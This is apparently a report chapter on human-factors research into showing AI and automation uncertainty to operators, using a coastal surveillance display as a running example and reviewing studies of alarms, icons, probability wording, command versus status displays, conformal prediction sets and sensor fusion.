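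### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. The developers choose one cutoff for the system's score, and any contact above it sets off the alarm. If most alarms are false, people tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as the *cry-wolf effect*. A *graded alarm*, also called a likelihood alarm, uses two or more cutoffs to divide alerts into levels such as "likely" and "possible".

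In the earlier example, 40 of the 140 flagged contacts had only a 5% chance of needing inspection, so they needn't set off an alarm at all. The other 100 had an average chance of 43%. A second cutoff might divide them like this:

| Alert level | Alerts | Need inspection | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Possible | 60 | 15 | 25% |

If the service has boat time for only 40 trips, answering the 40 "likely" alerts would catch 28 smugglers, while answering 40 of the 100 alerts at random would catch about 17. But an operator may also treat "possible" as permission to ignore an alert, even when she has boats available. Ignoring all 60 "possible" alerts would avoid 45 needless trips but miss 15 smugglers, which is as bad as making 135 needless trips. The label should therefore show that about one "possible" alert in four is right.

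Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms on people whose main task was tracking. Participants also had to monitor four numbers and judge whether a signal was present, while an automated monitor told them how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. Likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention and gave them information for their own decisions, without necessarily demanding more of their attention.

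Later results are less favourable. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a traffic display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. Three alert levels were no better than two. When there were more false alerts, the students complied less and did better on the tracking task. The researchers concluded that a fairly high rate of false alerts was justified because the consequences of missing a conflict were so serious.

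Perhaps an extra level helps only if it changes what people do next. A student pilot can check the traffic display at a glance, so he or she may do so after any alert. The surveillance operator has to commit a boat for three hours to answer an alert, so knowing which one to answer first is more useful to her.

### Faded icons and changed shapes

The surveillance display already has an icon for each contact, so the designer could show uncertainty by changing that icon. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence department, distinguishes between *intrinsic* methods, which alter the symbol itself, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something beside it, such as an error bar. A faded or blurred icon takes up no extra space, which is useful on a screen with dozens of contacts.

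In *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) tested icons and printed probabilities as ways to show uncertainty about whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly. They first checked that people could sort and rank icons from five sets by how uncertain they looked. They then put the best candidates on a simulated radar screen, where participants had to identify each contact. Some participants saw degraded icons, some normal icons with printed probabilities, and some degraded icons with printed probabilities. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014), a later paper on submarine displays, cites this study as one in which degraded or blended icons improved performance.

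Adding a number to an icon seems to help little. Chung and Wark describe a target-identification task in which people did worse with a symbol and a written confidence level than with the symbol alone, possibly because there was too much to read. In *Comparing uncertainty visualizations* (2011), participants decided when to engage objects that might be missiles heading for a city, and printing probabilities beside the icons had little effect on their performance.

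People in the missile experiment performed best when they could switch between displays. The surveillance display could therefore show a simple icon and give the exact score when the operator selects it. But selecting it has to be quick. Endsley and Kiris describe a 1986 flight simulation by Aretz and colleagues in which asking an expert system for advice took so much effort that overall mission performance fell. When the same kind of advice appeared automatically, pilots did better than with no advice.

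Fading may not be the best way to alter an icon. In *Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits*, a thesis at the University of Skövde in Sweden, Kolbeinsson (2013) had people read icons while flying a simulator. He took two sets of degraded icons from earlier research and made a third set that changed shape and colour. People read the third set much more accurately. Their readings of the degraded icons varied more, and they made more errors with these icons when there was no time pressure or distraction. It is hard to tell whether shape or colour helped, because the third set changed both.

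Operators may also overlook faded contacts because a faint icon looks unimportant. But an uncertain contact may be the one that most needs a second look. Changing the icon's outline from solid to broken would keep the contact visible, though a designer would have to test whether operators read it correctly.

### Showing where a contact might be

A map can show uncertainty about a position as a region where the detected object probably lies. Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested this with submarine officers. When officers listen for another vessel, they can tell the direction of its sound but not its distance, speed or course. Software calculates possible solutions as more sound arrives and the submarine manoeuvres, but several may fit the data for a long time.

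Fifteen officers, all instructors at the US Submarine School, completed the experiment. Seven were experts who taught subjects such as tactics, and eight taught other subjects such as navigation. Each officer worked through two scenarios, with a different display for each. One display listed possible solutions in a table, and the other showed them as lines and regions in several diagrams, including a map. The officers manoeuvred their own submarine and announced when they thought they knew enough to hit the other vessel with a torpedo. The researchers then calculated whether the shot would have hit.

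The hit rate was 80% with the spatial display and 62% with the table. The experts did equally well with both, at about 84% overall. The other officers hit 75% of the time with the spatial display and 54% over both displays, which implies a rate of about one third with the table. Officers averaged 582 seconds with the spatial display and 695 with the table, but the difference was not significant.

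Kirschenbaum and colleagues explain the result by saying that uncertainty is easiest to use when it is shown in the same form as the problem. With a table, an officer judging a vessel's location would have to turn the numbers into a mental picture. The officers' remarks while working fit this explanation. With the table, 31% of their remarks contained conclusions they couldn't have read directly from the screen, compared with 27% with the spatial display.

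However, the paper's run counts are inconsistent. Fifteen officers with two runs each make 30 runs, but the paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37. It also reports a significant difference between the two displays, but a standard test on hit rates of 80% and 62% would not find one with either 30 or 37 runs. The spatial display also contained more information, because it graded the whole range of possible solutions while the table listed only the most likely ones. Based on this study, a region on the map is a sensible choice for a less experienced operator, but these problems weaken the evidence for it.

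The way the display draws the region can also affect decisions. Hope (2005), in *Decision-making under spatial uncertainty*, a thesis at the University of Melbourne, asked about 100 people to watch a boat approach a restricted zone and say when they would turn away. The boat's position was uncertain by 10 metres and the boundary by 20. Each participant saw this uncertainty in four forms:

- dotted lines around the outer limits of where the boat and the boundary could be;
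- a written statement of the accuracy, such as "+/- 10m";
- a continually updated probability that the boat was inside the zone;
- shading that grew darker as that probability rose.

People turned away significantly sooner with the dotted lines than with any other display. They turned on average at frame 24 of the animation with the lines and at frame 30 with the probability. By frame 30, the display gave a 36% chance that the boat was already in the restricted zone. One participant said he hadn't wanted to cross a line but was happy to go further when the boundary looked fuzzy. The outer dotted line marked only the point where entering the zone became possible, but he treated it as the boundary.

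Neither turning point was clearly better, because Hope did not tell participants how bad it would be to enter the zone or to turn away too soon. Every display showed the uncertainty in some form, so the experiment can't show whether displaying it improved decisions. The shaded display also mistakenly showed the area definitely inside the zone as white instead of dark.

A second experiment in the thesis shows more clearly how uncertainty information can mislead people. Participants chose sites for an airport from a map that graded the land and marked each grade as certain or uncertain. In one question, both sites had the worst possible grade, but only one grade was certain. The uncertain site was the better choice, because it could turn out to be better than its grade but not worse. Only 21 of 50 people chose it, while 18 chose the site that was certainly bad and 11 had no preference.

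Avoiding options with unknown odds is called *ambiguity aversion*. It could affect the surveillance operator when she compares a contact marked "harmless, uncertain" with one marked "harmless, certain". If she needs to inspect one of them, the uncertain contact is the better choice, but the mark may make her less interested in it. The display could instead label that contact "may need inspection", so she knows what the uncertainty means for her decision.

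### Dots, bars and animated samples

Designers can also show a probability as a set of icons, such as 10 boats of which 3 are red. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, cite research in which counts had an advantage over percentages, especially for people less comfortable with numbers. They tested whether counts also help soldiers making fast decisions.

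Thirty-six soldiers took part in a virtual-reality exercise, and the researchers analysed the results of 29. A figure walked towards the participant, who had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether it was friend or enemy. In one part of the exercise, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the others, the system also showed its estimate above the box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

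Gardony and colleagues expected the dots to work best, but they found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. For distant figures with clear camouflage, however, soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong 18% of the time with the plain box and 33% with the dots. Their "friendly" answers were wrong 38% and 37% of the time. The researchers suggest that soldiers trusted the system more when the figure was hard to see. If so, the extra trust made their "enemy" answers less accurate, which in combat would mean more attacks on friendly soldiers. But the 18% and 33% estimates are both imprecise, so the increase may have been due to chance.

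A row of ten dots is also too coarse for the surveillance operator. The software rounded to the nearest 10%, so one filled dot would stand for anything from about 5% to 15%. Her threshold is 10%, so she couldn't tell which side of it the contact was on. She would need a grid of 100 icons, but she can't count those for 12 contacts at once. Grids are better suited to training material and reference cards.

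Some displays use animation instead. A *hypothetical outcome plot* shows a series of frames, each with one possible outcome chosen at random according to its probability. On the surveillance map, each frame might show the boat at one possible landing place. If it reached the northern beach in 3 of every 10 frames, the operator would see that the chance was about 30%, without having to understand an error bar. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which these plots helped people estimate distributions better than error bars did.

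The operator has to watch an animation for long enough to see the unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a 10% chance of appearing in each frame has about a 35% chance of not appearing in the first ten (0.9^10). If she looks away then, she may think that it can't happen. Chung and Wark found in their review that static displays were generally more effective than moving ones for decision-making. One exception, described by Kirschenbaum and colleagues, is a 1998 study by Mahan and colleagues in which people predicted when a ship would arrive at a pier. An animation that grew larger or faster with uncertainty improved their performance under the most difficult conditions, while numbers and spatial displays did not. This may be another case in which the form matched the problem, since arrival is a question of time.

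### How differently people read "likely"

Words are quick to read, but people attach different probabilities to them. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled that he and his colleagues had written in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

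Defining probability words helps only if readers see the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked people in 24 countries what such statements meant. Respondents read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings were closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

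People also disagree about which word fits a picture. In another part of Hope's navigation study, participants looked at still diagrams and said which zone the boat was in. For diagrams meant to show a boat "probably" in the restricted zone, 91 of 156 answers were "probably" and 60 were "definitely". For a boat "probably" in the permitted zone, only 15 of 158 answers were "definitely", while 34 gave an equal chance of either zone. Participants may have leaned towards the more cautious reading. A surveillance operator who radios "definitely inside the limit" after seeing a display that means "probably" would overstate the system's confidence.

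### Hedges and long answers from language models

Language models express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, so their wording can affect how much people believe them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's confidence in the system and how often they agreed with it. Their own answers became more accurate, though they still followed some wrong ones from the system. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

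The research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* found no such gain in accuracy, perhaps because the hedges were less reliable signs of a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and people reject half of the hedged answers and none of the others. If the model hedges every answer, people reject 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it hedges only 20 answers, 12 of them wrong, people reject 4 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Hedging everything is worse, unless people can easily find the right answer themselves.

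The length of an answer can also mislead people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If the surveillance system uses a language model to summarise a vessel's records, three fluent paragraphs may convince the operator that the owner is legitimate when the model has found only one old registry entry.

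A fixed format would reduce this risk. The summary could start with a line such as "Owner probably legitimate (60–80%), based on one registry entry from 2019". The service would choose the words and ranges in advance and check them against past cases, as it does with the system's other confidence scores. The model could still provide a longer explanation for operators who want one, but this would not affect the length of the first line.

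### Matching the format to the work

In the table below, E marks entries based on experiments and J marks entries based on judgment. Few of the experiments involved people doing surveillance work, so the E entries also need testing with the service's own operators.

| Format | Time pressure | Precision the decision needs | Operator's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium or low | High (E, mainly with students) | Choice between two or three actions (J) | Little needed (E) |
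| Percentage | Low when scores are close (E) | Comparison with a threshold (J) | Practice with the threshold (J) |
| Graded alarm | High, with other tasks to do (E, mixed results) | Which alert to answer first (J) | Must know how often each level is right (J) |
| Region on a map | Moderate (J) | Judging where a contact is (E, small study) | Helps non-experts most (E, small study) |
| Set of icons | Low (J) | No finer than one icon (J) | Suits people less comfortable with numbers (E) |
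| Animated samples | Low (J) | Rough spread of outcomes (E) | No statistics needed (E) |
| Word with a numerical range | Low to moderate (J) | Broad range only (J) | Little needed if the range is shown (E) |

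## Choosing between describing the situation and recommending an action

Suppose the flagged contact is moving at the speed of the current, and nobody on board answers the radio. The display could show "Contact matches a drifting vessel" or "Send the boat". The first message is an example of a *status display*, which gives the system's assessment of the situation and leaves the choice of action to the operator. The second is an example of a *command display*, which recommends the action.

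A command saves the operator a step, but it rests on a value judgement she can't see. If the contact has a 12% chance of needing inspection, sending the boat is right at the usual 10% threshold but wrong at the busy-night threshold of 18%. An operator who sees the 12% can apply the threshold that suits the night, but if she sees only "Send the boat", she can't tell which threshold the software used.

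A status display has its own cost, because the operator has to work out the response and may be slow or choose badly.

### Wrong advice about ice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of display before the experiment on showing pilots the icing aid's confidence. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had a status display showing where the ice was, another had a command display showing how to respond, and a baseline group had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

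Accurate information helped pilots with either display. When it was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots without an aid. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the stall rates for the two displays combined:

| Information | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Judging by those rates, an aid with 70% reliability did more harm than good. If it was right in 70% of the cases behind these rates, pilots using it would have stalled in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39% of them, compared with 30% without it. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time. This assumes that pilots would react to a more reliable aid in the same way, but they might trust it more and do even worse when it failed.

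Wrong information did the most harm with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. One likely reason is that pilots can check a diagnosis against other evidence. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls, which gives some indication of where the ice is. Pilots can notice that the shaking doesn't fit a display reading "tailplane ice", but they may follow an instruction without making a diagnosis.

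This experiment also helps interpret the National Academies committee's figure that people who receive wrong advice are 30–60% more likely to err, which could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The committee cites Sarter and Schroeder for the figure, along with Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) and Olson and Sarter (1999). In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, the stall rate rose by 59 percentage points, nearly tripling. That fits the committee's range only if the range is in percentage points, which is the more worrying reading.

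The problem extends beyond icing aids. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) addresses planning software that becomes unreliable in situations its designers didn't anticipate. Thirty airline pilots planned routes with different versions of such a system while thinking aloud. The system's design strongly influenced both how the pilots explored their options and how well they performed.

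Status information can mislead people too. The National Academies committee cites experiments by Yeh and Wickens in which automation highlighted possible targets in a scene. People were more likely to choose a highlighted target, even when it was wrong, and to miss targets that were not highlighted. Even without an instruction, a flag on the surveillance map could similarly draw the operator's attention away from an unflagged smuggler.

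### One suggested route against a map of the possibilities

A display can help with a decision without choosing for the operator. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested this with eight helicopter pilots, who flew between targets in a simulator while avoiding areas of bad weather. Each pilot used three displays:

- a basic map of the targets and the weather;
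- an *advisory display*, which added the shortest safe route with at most one turn;
- a *constraint-based display*, which added the area where a single turn would keep the helicopter clear of the weather, with ellipses showing how much distance each turning point would add.

The researchers then created two situations that the software couldn't handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and required two turns. In the other, the software ignored a new area of bad weather that appeared on the map and suggested a route straight through it.

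| Display | Pilots who flew through the gap | Pilots who took the shorter way round the new weather |
|---|---|---|
| Basic map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Advisory | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Constraint-based | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

After correction for the number of tests, the difference between displays was statistically significant for the gap but not for the new weather. In the new-weather case, the pilots could see that the suggested route was unsafe, but half of them still went round the weather on the suggested side, which was the longer way. Friesen and colleagues think the suggestion may have primed them to choose the first workable route in the same direction.

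Showing constraints avoided the harm that the suggested route caused, but pilots with the basic map made just as many good choices. Some pilots found the constraint-based display hard to learn and complained that they had to work too much out for themselves. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for caution about single suggestions than for displaying constraints.

The advisory display was useful when its assumptions held. On the course without new weather, pilots using it never wrongly believed they had enough fuel to finish, whereas this happened four times with the basic map and five times with the constraint-based display. When new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots in this part of the analysis overestimated their fuel for the next leg with the advisory display, compared with one with the constraint-based display and none with the basic map. This difference was not statistically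 significant. All three pilots who overestimated their fuel with the advisory display had taken the longer route.

The pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, even when its route went through bad weather. *Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance* (Friesen and Masarati, 2021) reported an earlier experiment in which pilots preferred advice in normal conditions and constraints in unexpected ones. A service shouldn't choose between these designs based on which one operators prefer, because the pilots in the later experiment preferred the display that led them to the worst decisions.

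The surveillance map might show constraints by marking the area the patrol boat could reach before a contact landed. The operator could then see that sending the boat north would put a southern contact out of reach, but she would still have to decide which contact mattered more.

### Descriptive and prescriptive wording of biased advice

A description and a command can differ by a single sentence. *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read about people in mental health crises and decided whether to call for medical help or the police. Some received advice from an AI that was biased against African-American and Muslim men.

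The advice was either a recommended action (*prescriptive* wording) or a flag that the case involved a risk of violence (*descriptive* wording). Without advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. With biased recommendations, both clinicians and non-experts chose to call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Participants who saw biased flags still made unbiased decisions.

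This is good evidence that people can resist a biased description more easily than a biased instruction, and that professional training doesn't remove the difference. But descriptive flags may also have less influence when they are correct. Before choosing descriptive wording for this reason, a service should check how often its operators act on correct flags as well as how often they reject wrong ones.

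A description can still steer operators toward an action. "Probable smuggling boat" describes a situation, but everyone in the surveillance room knows what action usually follows. "Small boat, no transponder, moving with the current" makes it easier to consider that the boat might be a drifting yacht.

### Ranked lists of options

If a display gives only one answer and that answer is wrong, the display doesn't help the operator find the right one. It could instead list several possibilities, with the most likely first. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams* with 286 people, who each typed descriptions of 24 images. Some saw the AI's best guess, some saw its five best guesses, and a control group saw none.

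People without advice gave the exact label for 25% of the images. Those who saw one suggestion averaged 47%, and those who saw five ranked suggestions averaged 50%. Under a looser standard, which accepted "hardware" for a picture of a nail, the figures were 75% for one suggestion and 79% for five. Showing confidence bars beside the suggestions did not significantly change accuracy.

Ranking the suggestions had more effect on how difficult the task felt than on accuracy. People who saw five suggestions in alphabetical order rated the difficulty at 4.3 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for those who saw five in ranked order. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. An alphabetical list may take more effort because it doesn't show people where to start.

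The extra options brought only a small gain, and some of it may come from the task, because participants had to match a label chosen by somebody else. A list could supply a word they hadn't thought of, even if they recognised the object. The surveillance operator has only a few fixed labels, so she doesn't need help with vocabulary. A list would help her mainly by reminding her that a contact labelled "smuggler" could also be a drifting yacht.

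A fixed-length list also shows the same number of labels in easy and hard cases. If the system is almost certain that a contact is a fishing boat, four more labels add clutter. If it is very unsure, even five labels might leave out the right one.

### Prediction sets

A *prediction set* is a list of possible labels whose length varies from case to case. Its designers choose how often it should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time, and the system lists as many labels as that requires. The usual method is *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data.

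Suppose the developers have 99 held-out contacts. For each one, they take the probability that the system gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. If the contact was a fishing boat and the system gave that label 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the system thought the truth was unlikely. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

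Here n is the number of contacts and α is the share of sets allowed to miss the right label. With 99 contacts and α = 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, each set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%.

For tonight's contact, the system might give 55% to "smuggler", 25% to "drifting vessel", 16% to "fishing boat" and 4% to "pleasure craft". The operator would see the first three labels. If another contact scored 97% for "fishing boat", she would see only that label. The length of the list therefore shows her roughly how uncertain the system is.

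The method works because a new contact's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the 100 scores, provided the contact comes from the same kind of traffic and conditions as the other 99. Its score therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th score in the original list. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, but if they are poor, the sets will tend to be longer.

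However, the 90% is an average over all contacts, and the sets may be much less reliable for one label. If 5% of contacts are smugglers, the sets could contain the right label for 94% of harmless boats but only 20% of smugglers and still reach 90% overall. The developers can prevent this by setting a separate cutoff for each label. With 50 known smugglers and the same 90% target, they would set the smuggler cutoff at the 46th-lowest of those 50 scores.

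Conditions matter as well. The method gives no guarantee in fog if all the recorded contacts date from clear nights.

A prediction set may also leave out the label that should make the operator act. With a 15% cutoff, a contact with a 12% chance of being a smuggler won't have "smuggler" in its set. But the operator's threshold for acting is 10%, so she should send the boat. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the service could include "smuggler" whenever its probability is at least 10%, whatever cutoff it uses for the other labels.

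Human trials have found benefits from conformal prediction sets, but only under some conditions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. This supports letting the length of the set vary.

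*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels, with the AI's single best answer and with a fixed number of its best answers. For easy images, people did no better with prediction sets and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage for images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were short. An easy image may need only one answer, and a long set leaves the person with many labels to choose from.

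Designers must also decide whether operators may choose an answer outside the set the system offers. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found that 2,751 participants performed better when they had to choose from the set than when they could always choose an answer outside it. For example, if the set contains the right answer 90% of the time and operators pick it in 95% of those cases, they would be right 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, which is better than an operator who is right 80% of the time alone.

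But someone restricted to the set can never be right when the set omits the true label. The surveillance operator may recognise a smuggler's boat from a previous arrest, and a display that prevented her from entering "smuggler" would waste that knowledge. The restriction makes more sense for routine sorting, where a wrong label does little harm and the person has no outside information.

### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

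The operator can see the system's advice straight away or only after she has formed her own view. The National Academies committee found that this order affects decision quality, based on the study by Layton and colleagues. If she judges the radar track first, the system's label can't influence her judgement, and the service has a record of what she thought before she saw the label. If she and the system then disagree, she knows the contact needs a closer look.

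Her first judgement stays independent, but she can still abandon a correct answer when she sees the advice, as some of the pathologists did. The service should ask for a reason when she changes her mind, or at least keep her original judgement on the screen beside the system's.

The extra work could be small. If she takes 30 seconds to record a first judgement for each of the 140 flagged contacts in the trial, that is 70 minutes, compared with 420 hours of boat time to respond to them all. But she would need to see the contacts before their flags appeared, and the system would have to select them without revealing which ones it had flagged, for example by mixing in a few unflagged contacts.

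Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, proposes a more gradual approach, in which the AI helps with the steps that lead to a decision and makes any recommendation towards the end. He developed the idea partly through qualitative studies with pilots, using the example of diverting a flight to another airport. In separate experiments with untrained people, he found that they were especially likely to rely too much on the AI when decisions were hard and after repeated use. Explanations that listed the features behind the AI's answer reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

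In the surveillance room, the system might first show when the transponder signal disappeared, then how the track compares with the current, and then which landing places the contact could reach. The operator would form her own view along the way and ask for the recommendation last. The evidence for this sequence as a whole is still thin, since pilots' comments on a design don't show that the design improves decisions. The sequence also won't help if she starts clicking through the earlier steps just to reach the recommendation.

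### Task context instead of an explanation

Designers can also support the operator's judgement by showing her the conditions the system is working with. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compares this with explaining the AI's answer. It analyses data from 180 people recruited online, who played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Participants studied six charts of a proposed flight path, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

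The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. One group of participants received a one-sentence explanation of the AI's recommendation. A second group began with three screens of context on the weather, the probe's navigation data and the probe's expected angle of entry, and judged for themselves whether conditions were risky. A third group received both the context and the explanation, and a fourth received neither.

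People's final decisions were correct about 70% of the time with neither context nor an explanation, and about 80% of the time with either or both. People who had only the explanation deferred slightly more to the AI. Those who saw the context were less inclined to over-rely on the AI and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. Both kinds of help made the task more mentally demanding.

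Context might help in this case because the AI's errors depended on the weather, which the context screens showed. The explanation always supported the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted it. Such an explanation offers a reason for a wrong answer without telling the user that the system is working in conditions it handles poorly.

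The evidence on deference is weaker than that on accuracy. Srivastava and Feigh measured how often people changed their decision to match the AI, which counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference in this measure, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. The data for the group with only context and the group with no help came from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to all four groups in a single study.

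Related work has found similar results. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports that showing people the information behind a recommendation improved their performance and reduced over-reliance on an imperfect AI. Participants could also tell when to trust its advice.

For the surveillance operator, context would include the visibility, the tide and how long the camera has had the contact in view. An explanation might read "Flagged because of slow speed and no transponder", which could describe either a smuggler or a yacht with a dead battery. If the operator can see that the camera has captured only four seconds of clear footage, she has a reason to question the label.

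### When a command is worth the risk

Commands are easiest to justify when the operator has no time to interpret a description. Suppose the patrol boat is crossing a shipping lane in fog and a freighter appears 30 seconds ahead. A crew that sees "Vessel crossing from left" must still work out which way to turn. "Turn right" removes that step, which matters because a ten-second delay could be as bad as a wrong turn.

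After the icing experiment, Bragg and colleagues suggested that command displays may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of a wrong action. They favoured status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But an emergency often combines urgency with severe consequences. Their own example of an urgent problem is a stall, and the wrong response to a stall can be fatal.

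A calculation can help to settle such cases. Let r be the reliability of the information, g the fall in the operator's error rate when she gets a correct command instead of a correct description, and d the rise in her error rate when she gets a wrong command instead of a wrong description. If all errors are equally harmful, a command is better when

r × g > (1 − r) × d,

which rearranges to

r > d / (g + d).

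Suppose a correct command prevents 5 more errors per 100 cases than a correct description because it saves time, while a wrong command causes 30 more per 100 than a wrong description. Commands are then better if the system is right more than 30/35, or 86%, of the time. If operators have plenty of time and a correct command prevents only 1 more error per 100, the system must be right more than 30/31, or 97%, of the time. If the errors caused by wrong commands are also twice as harmful as the others, the first threshold rises from 86% to 92%.

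Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability. By this calculation, perfect reliability is too strict a standard when a delay causes many errors. But r must be the reliability in the conditions where the command will appear. For a collision warning, those conditions include fog.

The service can estimate g and d by having operators use both displays in a simulator, with correct and incorrect information in each. It should also test operators with no aid, because even the better display may do more harm than good. The combined stall rates suggest this happened in the icing experiment.

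For most contacts, the surveillance operator has minutes to decide, so a description with a probability is safer. The patrol boat's collision warning could instead be a command with a short reason, such as "Turn right: ship crossing from left". The crew could start turning at once and check the reason against the radar during the turn.

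## Showing how sure the fused sensor picture is

A probability such as 55% is easier to judge if the operator knows which sensors it came from. An older console would have shown her a radar screen, a camera monitor and a list of transponder messages, and she would have known that the camera was useless in fog and that the radar sometimes showed waves as small boats. A fused display replaces all three with one symbol on a map, so a contact that three sensors have followed for an hour can look the same as one that the radar has picked up twice.

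### What the single symbol hides

Endsley and Kiris warned in 1993 that an expert system that gathered and fused sensor data automatically would probably obscure which sensor the data came from. Fighter pilots had judged data largely by its source, because they knew each sensor's weaknesses. Unless designers found a way to compensate, pilots would know less about how far to trust a decision than they had without the system.

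The same report describes two ways to handle uncertain data, which Emerson, Reising and Britten-Austin set out in 1987. The system can attach a probability to each uncertain item and let the pilot decide how to interpret it, or it can apply a preset rule and show only the result. A rule saves the pilot work but discards information that may matter later in the flight. Many pilots said they would rather see the probabilities.

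The surveillance system might use the camera's label whenever the radar and the camera disagree. At dusk, this rule would give the operator a clean and mostly correct picture. An hour later, in fog, it could give her a wrong label without showing her that the radar data contradicted it.

Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011) point out in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments* that fusion can also create uncertainty that was not in the original data. For example, the software may pair the radar track of one boat with the camera image of another 200 metres away. Both sensors are working correctly, but the contact on the map is a mixture of two vessels. Atoyan and colleagues add that operators who used to combine the data in their heads may find the software's reasoning a black box if it differs from their own.

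Despite these problems, designers should keep the combined picture rather than go back to three screens, and restore the information that the operator needs to question it. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, cite a 1997 study by O'Brien and Wickens in which pilots sometimes made better judgements from integrated information than from separate displays.

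### Two sensors and one probability

Some arithmetic shows how much a single figure can leave out. On this coast, 5% of contacts need inspection, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the radar shows a contact drifting slowly, as 60% of the contacts that need inspection do and 10% of the harmless ones. The drift is six times as likely to come from a contact that needs inspection, so it favours "inspect" by 6 to 1. The software combines this with the base rate by multiplying the odds:

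odds of needing inspection = base-rate odds × strength of radar evidence × strength of camera evidence

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet classified by any sensor | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Radar favours "inspect" by 6 to 1 | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Radar and camera each favour "inspect" by 6 to 1 | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| Radar favours "inspect" by 6 to 1, and a second source repeats the radar | 6 to 19 | 24% |
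| Radar favours "inspect" by 6 to 1, and camera favours "do not inspect" by 6 to 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |

The 65% is correct only if the sensors are independent. Independent here means that among contacts of the same kind, such as harmless boats, a misleading report from one sensor doesn't make a misleading report from the other more likely.

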